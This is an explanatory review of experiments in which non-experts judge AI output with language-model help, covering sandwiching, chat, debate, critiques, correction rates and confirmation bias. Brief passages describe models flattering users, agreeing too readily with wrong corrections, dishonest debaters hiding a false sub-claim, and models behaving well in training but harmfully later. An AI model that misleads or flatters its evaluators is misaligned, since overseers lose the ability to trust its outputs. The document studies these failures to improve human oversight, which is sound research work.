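# Non-expert evaluation of specialised tasks with language-model assistance

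## What assisted evaluation is and how it is measured

In assisted evaluation, a person judges an AI system's output with help from a language model (a system trained to read and produce text) and gives the final verdict. Most experiments on it recruit non-experts, who lack some knowledge or skill they would need to judge the task reliably alone. For example, someone who has never programmed may have to say whether a piece of code works, or someone with no medical training may have to pick the right answer to a medical exam question. The model has more of the relevant knowledge than the participant, but it also makes mistakes, and the participant cannot easily tell which of its statements are wrong.

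### Why an evaluator's mistakes matter

A Go program can learn without a human judge because a computer can count its wins and losses. Most work in language, including advice, summaries and legal drafting, has no such score, so developers collect human ratings. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare outputs and mark the ones they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and adjust the original model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, omits the reinforcement learning but uses the same human preferences.

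If raters make the same mistake often enough, the reward model learns it, and training then pushes the original model towards whatever the raters wrongly liked. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example that reward models tend to score longer answers higher even when they are no better. Perhaps raters were rewarding informative answers, which happen to be longer, and the reward model picked up on the length. Or perhaps raters who were tired or could not follow the content used length as a stand-in for quality.

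The second explanation is the worrying one for specialised work, where the rater often cannot follow the content. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* that once models do work people cannot assess, feedback may reward output that only looks good, including misleading claims and flattery of the user. Testing has the same weakness, because an auditor who overlooks a dangerous step in an AI system's plan will pass the plan as safe.

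### When checking is easier than making

Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI systems reliably even when they outperform their supervisors at the task. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, count labels, reward signals and critiques as supervision, and require that supervision stay effective after models reach broadly human-level performance. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean covering a very large number of outputs. Shah and colleagues set the target that a person's feedback on an output should be as good as it would be if that person understood every reason the system had for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect on the decision.

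The main reason to think a person could get anywhere near this is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding the two prime factors of a large number can take a very long time, but multiplying them to check the answer takes a moment. Computer scientists formalise this distinction with the class P, which contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and the class NP, which contains those whose solutions it can verify quickly. Shah and colleagues compare this to RLHF, in which people rate outputs that they need not be able to write.

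A model can make the checking easier still. In Shah and colleagues' example, an AI system drafts a legal contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify in full. If a second AI system points to a few lines and explains what is wrong with them, a person can quickly decide whether those lines defeat the purpose of the contract.

This can fail in several ways. Some outputs are too hard to verify, just as some problems lie beyond NP. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program whose moves top players probably could not reliably recognise as good. Confirming a flaw is also easier than confirming that no flaws exist. The person reading the contract can check the lines that the second system flagged, but learns little about the thousands of pages that it did not flag.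 Assessing the explanation of a flaw may also take expertise. One response is to have another model criticise the criticism, which leads towards debate. Debate can then run into the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many sub-claims, only one of them false, and neither side knows which. The honest debater can only guess where the error lies, so the debate does not help the human judge.

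Experiments are needed to show how often these failures occur with real people and real models. Such experiments are difficult when no one can do the task better than the model, because there is then no one who can tell whether the supervision worked.

### Sandwiching

Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested getting around the obstacle by choosing the supervisors. Her first example is health advice. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on a great deal of text about symptoms and remedies, and she thought it could potentially give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. By default, though, it produced the kind of text a random internet user might write. She asked how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell they had succeeded.

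She proposed to "sandwich" the model between people who are less capable at the task and people who are more capable, and then find ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgements of the more capable one. Her examples were non-programmers training a model to write short functions, people who know little economics or physics training one to answer long questions in those fields, and people fluent in only one of two languages training one to translate between them.

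Bowman and colleagues, who ran the first sandwiching experiment, turned the proposal into a set of rules for three parties:

- The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but lack something crucial. They work with the model and try to reach answers that they have good reason to trust.
- The model has most or all of the knowledge the task needs, but nobody can count on it to use that knowledge properly.
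- The experts stay out until the end, when they score the result.

The ban on expert help includes material that experts wrote beforehand. In the medical version, non-clinicians would have to get a model to give only appropriate advice without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. They might put the same problem to the model in many ways and accept only answers that stay consistent and come with reasonable-sounding evidence. Bowman and colleagues do not claim that this would always work, and clinicians would check at the end how often it had failed.

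The ban exists because the experiment simulates a future in which no better experts are available. Cotra argues that if a form of help works across many fields and for people of varying ability, without having the experts' knowledge built into it, there is no particular reason to expect it to stop working when the model moves from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them.

The argument depends mostly on that step, which is an extrapolation. Cotra was very unsure how the research would look past that point. She also conceded that her proposed projects did little to address a model that behaves well during training and harmfully later. Shah and colleagues raise the related worry that researchers running debate experiments often create the gap in ability by hiding information from the judge, whereas the gap between people and a superhuman system would probably also include reasoning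 and persuasiveness. A sandwiching experiment based on missing knowledge has much the same limitation. It gives good evidence about people who lack facts, but weaker evidence about people whom the system can out-argue.

Suitable tasks are also becoming harder to find. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than forty candidate benchmarks. Their most common reason for rejecting one was that models scored nearly perfectly on it, which would leave evaluators little to correct.

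### The forms of help

The experiments differ mainly in what the person receives from the model:

- Chat: the person questions the model freely and decides what to believe.
- Critique: the model describes a specific flaw in the output.
- Consultancy: one model argues for one answer, and in the "open" form it chooses which answer to defend.
- Debate: two models argue for opposing answers in front of the person.
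- Evidence: the model supplies search results and quotations without a verdict.
- Division into parts: the model splits the task into smaller questions and leaves to the person those it is unsure about.

Debate gives a model a reason to mislead the human judge, as does consultancy when the assigned answer is wrong. Bowman and colleagues consider this an advantage of debate for research, because a normally helpful model can then be used to test judges in conditions closer to the hard case, where a model is trying to mislead them.

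Assisted evaluation differs from hybridisation, in which the person and the model judge separately and a rule determines which answer to use. Some studies test both.

### Four comparisons

A good experiment needs four accuracy figures: the person alone, the model alone, the person with the model, and an expert reference. The difference between the person's accuracy with and without the model measures how much the model helped. The model's accuracy alone shows how accurate the evaluation would be without the person, but this comparison is fair only if the researchers get the best performance they can from the model. The expert reference, which can be specialists' accuracy or a trusted answer key, shows how much room for improvement remains.

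An answer key is cheaper than a panel of specialists, but it cannot show how well an expert using the same model would have done. Answer keys also contain errors. Shi and colleagues required their datasets to have label accuracy of at least 90%. A flawless evaluator would score only about 90% against a key with one wrong label in ten.

The person, the model and the team should also answer the same questions, because otherwise a difference in accuracy may come from one set being easier. Shi and colleagues excluded any task for which they could not obtain the human answer, the model answer and the correct answer independently of one another.

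Even with matched items, the way researchers combine answers can mislead. Shi and colleagues took the most common answer among several raters, which usually becomes more accurate as the number of raters grows. Some older ratings had no label for assistance, so they fell into the unassisted group by default. On one set of factual questions, the unassisted group therefore had 7.26 answers per question, against roughly 3.15 for the assisted groups. This difference alone made the unassisted group look better and reversed the apparent effect of assistance. The researchers caught the error and removed the older ratings.

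### Accuracy and the correction rate

Even when an experiment has all four figures, better results with the model than without it are not enough to show that people are supervising anything. A person who is less accurate than the model can improve by copying its answers. Researchers call this deference when the person adopts the model's answer without checking it independently, and over-reliance when the person accepts a wrong answer.

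To separate copying from judging, one has to sort the items by whether the model got them right. Let *p* be the model's accuracy. Let *r*, the retention rate, be the share of items the person gets right among those the model gets right. Let *c*, the correction rate, be the share the person gets right among those the model gets wrong. Then:

accuracy = *p*·*r* + (1 − *p*)·*c*

Shi and colleagues report the same two rates as *q*₁ and *q*₀. The formula also applies to unassisted people, who never see the model's answers, because researchers can do the sorting afterwards. Someone who copies every model answer has *r* = 1 and *c* = 0, so their accuracy is *p*, the same as the model's.

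Here is an invented example. The model is right on 70% of items, so *p* = 0.70. Without help, people have *r* = 0.75 and *c* = 0.40, which gives 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 64.5%. With help, *r* rises to 0.90 and *c* falls to 0.20, which gives 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 69%. Over 1,000 items the counts look like this:

| | Right where the model is right (of 700) | Right where the model is wrong (of 300) | Total right |
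|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 525 | 120 | 645 |
| Person with model | 630 | 60 | 690 |
| Model alone | 700 | 0 | 700 |

Accuracy rose by 4.5 points, but the correction rate halved. The team is still less accurate than the model alone, because it corrects 60 of the model's errors but makes 70 of its correct answers wrong. The team therefore doesn't show complementarity, which would require it to be more accurate than either member alone.

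The total alone would not show this. With *p* = 0.70, a team that scores 69% could be correcting none of the model's errors (*c* = 0, *r* ≈ 0.986) or all of them (*c* = 1, *r* ≈ 0.557). In the invented example, the help cuts the number of good answers that people get wrong from 175 to 70, but raises the number of model errors that they fail to correct from 180 to 240. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It looks bad for training in one way, because the additional uncorrected errors are ones the model already makes, so the feedback would tend to leave them in place or reinforce them.

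A real experiment shows a milder version of the pattern. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the model alone scored 37.7%. That is a large improvement over unassisted people, but a lead of only 0.6 points over the model, which is less than one question in a test set of 122. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were correct, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the model was wrong.

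## Specialised questions answered with a chat assistant

The simplest way to help an evaluator is to provide an ordinary chat assistant. In the first sandwiching experiment, in 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people with a chat assistant scored higher than either the assistant or people alone. A later reanalysis suggests that much of the gain on specialised questions came from a habit that stops working once the model's knowledge exceeds that of the person checking it. In two further experiments, which used questions chosen to make that habit useless, people with help did not score higher than the model.

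### The first sandwiching experiment

The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which the AI company Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful in conversation. Bowman and colleagues tested it on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. The first set, MMLU, consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which require specialised knowledge. The second, QuALITY, asks about texts of around 5,000 words that normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, so they had to rely on the assistant to find the relevant parts. Only MMLU tested people who lacked knowledge, because the difficulty on QuALITY came from the time limit.

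The data-labelling company Surge AI hired five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it, so any benefit from practice would have raised the unassisted scores. Participants could ask the assistant whatever they liked and could reset the conversation, which wiped the assistant's memory of it but left the text on the screen. They rated their confidence in every answer.

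Bowman and colleagues relaxed the sandwiching rules in several ways. They used answer keys and published estimates instead of a panel of experts, and they revealed the correct answer after each question so that participants could learn which tactics worked. People supervising a model on open questions would not get that feedback. The feedback seems to have made little difference to the scores, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted round.

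The researchers also excluded one participant from each group. Without help, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, while the remaining participants averaged 57% and 49%. Both beat the model's best result, so they could hardly count as non-experts. Bowman and colleagues thought the two were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, but could not fully rule out cheating. They concede that the exclusion makes it harder to see cases in which the assistant fails to help. It also means the human results come from eight people.

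| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, after five solved examples | 61.9 | not tested |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
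| Expert reference | 90.0 | 93.5 |

For the "best of 20" figures, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and the researchers kept the attempt that a reward model scored highest. On MMLU the model also saw five solved examples first. The weighted vote combines the four participants' answers and gives more weight to confident ones. The expert figure for MMLU is a guess by the benchmark's creators about how a committee of experts would do, and the figure for QuALITY comes from human teams with no time limit.

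Individual participants with the assistant beat the model's best result by about 10 points on both tasks, and beat unassisted participants by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. Assisted participants still scored well below the expert reference. These differences are approximate because the assisted and unassisted scores come from different questions, and the model's scores come from the full question sets. With only 100 questions per condition, chance in which questions were used could shift a human score by several points, though a 10-point lead is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

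As accuracy rose, average confidence rose too, from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Individuals' average confidence was close to the accuracy they reached, but the confidence of the combined votes was much too high. On MMLU, the vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions. Only 81% of those answers were right, so they included about 16 of the vote's 22 errors. On QuALITY, the vote reached the maximum on 89 questions and was right on 88% of them, so they included about 11 of its 14 errors. Someone who sent an expert only the answers below maximum confidence would have missed most of the errors.

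Part of the problem is that the four voters all consulted the same assistant, so their answers were not independent. Voting helps when people make different mistakes. On MMLU, it added 8.8 points to unassisted accuracy but only 2.6 points to assisted accuracy, which suggests that the assistant was leading several participants to the same wrong answers. On QuALITY, voting added 1.4 points without the assistant and 9.2 with it. The results probably differ because QuALITY participants had the text and could check the assistant against it.

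### How participants questioned the assistant

Conversations about MMLU questions averaged 10.9 turns and two resets. Participants learned to trust the assistant on single facts but not on long chains of reasoning, especially arithmetic. Many asked for definitions and background before asking the full question. One said this kept the assistant's false answers from influencing them early on. Bowman and colleagues connect this with an earlier finding that human-AI teams do worse when the system presents its answer before the person has tried the problem.

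In one property law question, a landowner sells farmland under a deed that limits later owners to lots of at least two acres, and the participant had to choose which of four kinds of provision this is. The participant first described the scenario without giving the options, and the assistant answered that it was a restrictive covenant. After a reset, the participant asked for definitions of three of the options, then asked which of them a limit on lot size would be. After another reset, the participant pasted in the whole scenario with all four options. After each reset, the assistant answered "negative covenant", which was correct.

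Another common tactic was to turn each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the chat between questions. If the assistant called two incompatible options true, the participant knew that it was unreliable on that point. Resets mattered because the assistant tended to stick to its earlier mistakes within a conversation. It also agreed too readily when participants corrected it, even when they were the ones who had misunderstood.

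On QuALITY, the time limit made this kind of cross-examination rare, and conversations averaged 6.3 turns and 0.1 resets. Participants mostly asked for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the text to see whether it was there. Even a paraphrase often contained a name or an unusual word that they could search for. The assistant helped less with questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, because it was more likely to invent details.

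The true-or-false tactic exposes a model's error only if the model's answers are inconsistent. Bowman and colleagues illustrate this weakness with a question about which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. The participant asked for background and then, in separate conversations, asked whether it was the laissez-faire style and whether it was the authoritarian one. The assistant rejected both and replied each time that the democratic or participative style had produced the most work. The participant, who had no other source to check, chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian".

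For this reason, among others, Bowman and colleagues do not claim that chat is good enough for supervising more capable systems. They add that the model had already had some training on the task, because multiple-choice questions are common on the web. Oversight will matter most on tasks less like the training data.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation Bias* (AAAI 2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for the gain on MMLU. Using transcripts from the 2022 experiment and from a replication with a stronger model, they compared conversations that ended in right answers with those that ended in wrong ones.

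On MMLU, participants had longer conversations on questions they got wrong, which one might not expect if cross-examination were producing the gains. They took an average of 5.6 turns on those questions and 4.5 on questions they got right, counting only the person's turns. Accuracy was highest when they did not consult the assistant at all, and participants who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. The replication showed the same pattern more strongly, with an average of 3.6 turns on questions answered correctly and 5.8 on the others. On QuALITY, the length of the conversation made no detectable difference in either dataset.

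Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy can beat both the person alone and the model alone, because the two know different things. It wouldn't have helped much on QuALITY, where participants didn't have time to read the text and so had little knowledge of their own to contribute.

The turn counts alone do not establish this, because people talk longer about hard questions and also get them wrong more often. The same pattern could appear even if every extra turn helped. Separating the effect of length from that of difficulty would require comparing long and short conversations about equally hard questions.

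A rough calculation shows that this strategy, which requires no skill at telling when the model is wrong, could account for the whole MMLU result. Suppose people guess among the four options whenever they don't know the answer. An unassisted score of 57.2% then means they know about 43% of the answers. If they keep those and copy the assistant's direct answers to everything else, which are also right 57.2% of the time, they score about 76%. The actual figure was 75.4%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, nearly 5 points below what participants achieved. Both calculations assume that people always recognise when they know something, and that the model does equally well on questions they know and questions they don't. These assumptions favour the strategy, but a participant who got the model to reason first could have copied better answers than these. These figures don't show whether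 participants actually used the strategy.

That is a problem for oversight because the strategy depends on the person knowing things that the model doesn't. In an invented example, a person knows the answers to 400 of 1,000 questions and copies the model on the other 600. The first model is right on 60% of each group, or 600 questions in total. The person corrects its 160 errors on the familiar questions, so the team gets 760 right. A stronger model gets 900 right, 390 of the familiar questions and 510 of the others. The person can correct only 10 errors, so the team gets 910. The share of the model's errors that the person corrects has fallen from 40% to 10%, and the team's lead over the model has fallen from 16 percentage points to 1. Both would be zero with a model that knew everything the person knows. The person never has to examine an argument, and their verdict on the unfamiliar questions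 adds no information.

### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, on questions hard enough that people would rarely know the answer. Both experiments covered contract law, evidence law, medicine (in practice, surgery) and Lojban, an artificial language whose grammar follows logical rules. Every question had two options, and the model answered 75% of the questions correctly.

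Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe the first experiment in full in an extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias*. They recruited 192 people through the online research platform Prolific and gave each four questions, one per field. The participants chatted with GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo-0301), which had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. The instructions explained the tactics that had seemed to work in 2022, including resets and true-or-false questions, and prohibited web searches. Half of the participants first read two short arguments by the model, one for each answer. The researchers wanted them to consider the opposite view, which might make them less inclined to accept the first answer they saw.

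Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly before the chat, slightly better than chance, and 71% afterwards. The model alone got 75%, significantly more than participants got after the chat, so they would have done better by copying its direct answers. Participants scored 69% if they had not read the two arguments and 73% if they had. The 73% was not significantly different from the model's score, but the planned tests found no overall benefit from reading the arguments.

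Each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. That is a correction rate of 37.5%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The overall accuracy of 71% implies a retention rate of about 82%.

Even the 37.5% overstates how often people caught the model. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations behind that figure and found that in 20 of them the model had given the correct answer this time. In another 12, the participant made a mistake, already knew the answer, broke the rules by looking it up, or learned nothing useful from the chat. In the remaining 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the correct answer from what they learned by asking in different ways. Participants therefore did something that could properly be called oversight in roughly one in five of all cases.

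Participants showed some ability to tell the model's correct answers from its wrong ones, but the chat moved them towards both. On average, it multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when that answer was correct and by about 2.2 when it was wrong.

The two arguments made people less willing to follow the model. In an exploratory analysis, those who had read them were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss on the questions it got right. This is the most promising result in the two experiments, but it needs confirmation because the researchers had not planned the analysis, and their planned test of whether the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones found no effect. The participants who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall. The extended version suggests this was because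 the other group trusted the model more, and the model was usually right.

Half of the participants also knew they could earn a £6 bonus for a questioning strategy that made the model at least 10 percentage points more accurate when it imitated them. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect, and nobody earned it. The participant who came closest raised the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions from 75% to 84.9%. That person's conversations were very long, and Recchia and colleagues think the conversations worked mainly by making the model reconsider its first answer, much as a prompt to reason step by step would. They also warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken.

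### Twenty minutes of online research

Seven minutes of chat with no outside source is a weak test of what a careful person could do, so for their main experiment Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, paid them $17.50 per question, and gave them 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read a written answer by GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) and estimated the probabilities again. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using any AI chatbot, and gave their last estimate. They knew that the model's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

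Half of them also received six research suggestions, which the same model had written to help people check its answer. One question required choosing the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. GPT-4's answer depended on the claim that one of two similar-looking verbs means "cry" and the other "scream", and its first two suggestions were to look up those verbs.

The suggestions did not help. People who had them got 73% right, compared with 74% for people without them and 75% for the model alone. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with suggestions were slightly less accurate (72% against 74%). In the second wave, where the researchers paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer and changed some instructions, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Participants with suggestions moved less towards the model's answer than those without when it was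 right, but just as far when it was wrong.

A small comparison group of ten people answered the questions using web searches but no AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them, at 89.6% and 87.5%, beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored only 50.0% and 58.3%. Scores in this group varied two to three times as much as in the assisted groups. This would be expected if seeing the model's answer moved people's scores closer to the model's own, raising those of weak researchers and lowering those of strong ones. The group was small and was not part of the randomisation, so the result is not conclusive, but it suggests that an evaluator who is good at research may do better without seeing the model's answer first.

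Reading the model's answer made participants more confident in it, as one would expect. The most worrying finding is that the research they then did to test the answer made them even more confident, even on questions where the answer was wrong. This also happened in the second wave, when correct answers paid well.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, favour and remember information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer to a legal or medical question usually contains many true statements. A participant who checks some of them and finds them true trusts the conclusion more, although the error lies elsewhere. One participant, who had followed all the suggestions, found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and decided the AI must be right. Another could not make sense of the legal question and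 leaned towards the model's answer because the model was usually correct.

Participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, which means they were weighing their evidence badly. In an individual case, some increase in confidence is justified if the model is usually right and an honest search turns up nothing against it, since the person can't know that the answer is wrong. Across all the wrong answers, however, some searches should turn up a contradiction, and those should lower confidence by more than the fruitless searches raise it. Average confidence should therefore have fallen, at least on the log-odds scale that the researchers used. Participants may have been biased, or they may have overestimated their chances of finding an error if there was one, and either would do the same damage to a training label.

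The suggestions were also poor. For the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions, and only 55% of those it had marked as high priority, were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think the extra reading may also have led people to work through a list mechanically instead of thinking critically. They also trained a later model, GPT-4o, on 72 records of how the top two performers had searched, but the research notes it then produced did not help it answer more accurately than when it was asked the question directly.

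The researchers say that their null results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They tested two simple methods on two-option questions and did not test multi-turn debates. Their main experiment had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Confirmation bias might be less of a problem with stronger methods, expert judges or tasks that are easier to check. The researchers recommend that future experiments compare any new method with open consultancy, in which people simply see the answer the model chose and its reasons. They knew of no published test in which human judges had beaten that baseline with a frontier model as the consultant.

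### Medical decisions by lay people

Outside oversight research, people already consult chatbots about things they can't judge for themselves, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Germany with 600 people who had no professional medical training. Each participant read one of 27 symptom descriptions written by real patients and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and caring for the problem at home. They then chose again after reading advice, which came from ChatGPT for 299 of them and from Ada, a symptom-assessment app, for the other 301.

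ChatGPT's advice made no difference overall, with 54.8% of decisions correct before and 54.2% after. Ada's advice raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases, or about 70%, so people who always followed its advice would probably have done better.

Overall accuracy did not change with ChatGPT, but people's decisions became more cautious. Most people (83%) kept their first decision, 13% chose something more urgent and 4% chose something less urgent. After reading the advice, people recognised 90.9% of the emergencies, up from 68.2%, although there were too few such cases for the difference to be statistically significant. On problems that patients could treat at home, accuracy fell from 16.3% to 8.1% with ChatGPT but rose from 13.1% to 36.9% with Ada. Whether the cautious errors are acceptable depends on how one weighs protecting some patients against sending others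 to the doctor unnecessarily.

This trial is a weaker test of chat than the experiments above because participants saw a finished reply to a standard question, could not ask anything further, and spent only about four minutes on the survey. The model may also not have been much more accurate than the participants. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that language models alone made 57.8% to 76.0% of such decisions correctly and lay people alone 47.3% to 62.4%. The trial also gives no usable correction rate. It lists 170 people in the Ada group who began with a wrong decision and received correct advice, but if 53.2% of the 301 were right at the start, only about 141 can have been wrong.

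Another 24 people, who did use ChatGPT or Ada themselves, described in interviews how they decided. Those who had had similar symptoms, or were otherwise sure, decided at once and saw little reason to consult anything. Those who were unsure looked for advice. This matches the first half of the answer-or-defer strategy, though nobody had asked these people to supervise a model. They followed the second half less consistently. They accepted advice that fitted their own experience, but when it conflicted with what they had thought, they often decided to see a doctor. Some evaluators can also pass hard cases to a specialist, but the sandwiching rules forbid it.

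### Biology tests with newer models

With more recent models, assisted novices have outscored experts on some benchmarks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how novices with access to language models performed on several biology benchmarks. Their mean score was higher than the experts' on HPCT (0.413 against 0.310) and VCT (0.277 against 0.222), but lower on MBCT (0.253 against 0.325).

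Assisted novices matched or beat experts on two benchmarks. But on HPCT the models alone averaged 0.411, about the same as the novices who used them, so novices could have beaten the experts there by copying the models' answers. The best model alone had the highest score on most of the benchmarks, and on some the novices fell far behind it. Assisted novices scored 0.253 on MBCT and 0.422 on LAB-Bench, and would have done much better by copying, since the models alone scored 0.492 and 0.605.

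The exception was HLE, a set of more open-ended questions. The assisted novices scored 0.278 on it, compared with 0.211 for the best model and 0.107 for the average one. If everyone answered the same questions, the novices must have correctly answered at least 8% of those the best model got wrong. The study suggests that going back and forth with a model is particularly useful on less structured tasks. But repeated questioning may have drawn better answers out of the models than the standard test did, so the novices' higher score does not necessarily mean they could recognise a wrong answer.

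## Model-written critiques of summaries

A model-written critique points people to a specific flaw, whereas with a chat assistant they have to work out what to ask. At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested critiques of summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. People shown the critiques listed about 50% more flaws than people who were not. The researchers could not show that critiques made people's overall verdicts more accurate. They also found that their models were better at detecting that a summary was flawed than at identifying what was wrong with it.

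### One model for answers and critiques

The main task was topic-based summarisation, in which the model summarises what a text says about one subject. Contractors (the "labellers") wrote and answered over 6,000 questions of this kind about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They chose topics that a reader could not cover by searching for a keyword.

The researchers then trained a single model to imitate people on this task and several related ones:

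- Answer the question with a short summary.
- Say whether an answer contains any flaw.
- Critique an answer by describing one flaw in it.
- Judge whether a critique points out a real shortcoming.
- Refine an answer, with or without a critique to work from.

The second and fourth tasks require a yes or no, and the probability the model assigns to "yes" can serve as a score. This gives a flaw score for each answer and a helpfulness score for each critique.

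In one example, the passage is a story told by a subject of "king Steve", who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft. When asked about the setting, the model answered that it was a medieval kingdom and described the king and the narrator. The critique read, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The refined answer added that the kingdom was in Minecraft.

When the model criticises its own summary like this, the result is called a self-critique. Because the critic and the writer are trained jointly, Saunders and colleagues expect any information about a mistake that is available to the writer to be available to the critic too. The test is relevant to oversight because a developer has no stronger model to criticise its strongest one.

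### What people found with and without critiques

In the main experiment, labellers read a question and a summary that answered it, then listed as many different flaws as they could find. The passages being summarised were very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. The labellers had no time limit but were instructed to read only as much of the passage as they needed.

Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a labeller wrote the other two, an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. One person criticised each summary without help, and another did so with up to eight critiques from the model, ranked by the model's own helpfulness scores. The second person could click a critique to copy it into their own list and edit it there.

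The labellers could read the passage and understood the task, and OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that the models were no more capable than the labellers, so this was not a sandwiching experiment. The critic had also learned from critiques by the same pool of labellers, so it mostly pointed out flaws that a more careful colleague might have noticed. The results therefore apply to evaluators who overlook flaws, and only indirectly to those who lack the knowledge to judge.

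The 50% figure covers all critiques, valid or not. Assisted people took about as many critiques from the model as unassisted people wrote. They wrote only about half as many of their own as the unassisted group did, presumably because the model had already listed some of what they would have noticed. Roughly two thirds of their critiques therefore came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of those.

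Critiques of every severity became more common, but minor ones increased the most. Most of the model's critiques pointed out omissions, and the number of false statements that people caught rose less. The model's help barely changed how long people took. In an earlier trial, people listed an average of 0.74 flaws without help, 1.06 with four model critiques and 1.31 with eight, and spent about six minutes in all three conditions.

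The misleading summaries made it possible to check whether people were simply accepting bad critiques, since more critiques would be no improvement if they were. The labeller who had planted the flaw in a summary could say whether others had found it, and also judged whether the other critiques were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Person alone | Person with critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
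| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The first row is the best evidence in the experiment because the flaw was planted, so someone knew what it was. Each percentage has a margin of 5 points, apparently one standard error, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Even with help, people missed the flaw more than half the time.

The share of invalid critiques hardly changed, at 27% without help and 29% with it. But because people listed more critiques with help, the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Someone who used the assisted lists to correct a summary would fix more real flaws but also make more needless changes.

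### Whether the verdicts improved

Labellers also rated each summary from 1 to 7. Without help, they found something to criticise in 54% of the model's summaries and gave an average rating of 5.6. With help, they criticised 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. They were stricter with help, but the ratings alone can't show whether they were more accurate, because no one had established what rating each summary deserved. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good summary may look like a good critique of a poor one.

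One of their randomly chosen samples shows that readers can find different flaws in a summary and still give it the same rating. A labeller had changed a summary about Azerbaijan's interior ministry to mention judges where the passage mentioned the police. The unassisted reader missed this and complained only about omitted duties. The assisted reader found the error with the model's help and called it major, but both readers gave the summary 5 out of 7.

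The researchers had first tried a more direct test, in which people compared summaries and were scored against the combined judgement of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people significantly improved accuracy, while those written by the model produced only a small improvement that could have been due to chance. The researchers gave up on the test because it needed too much labelling.

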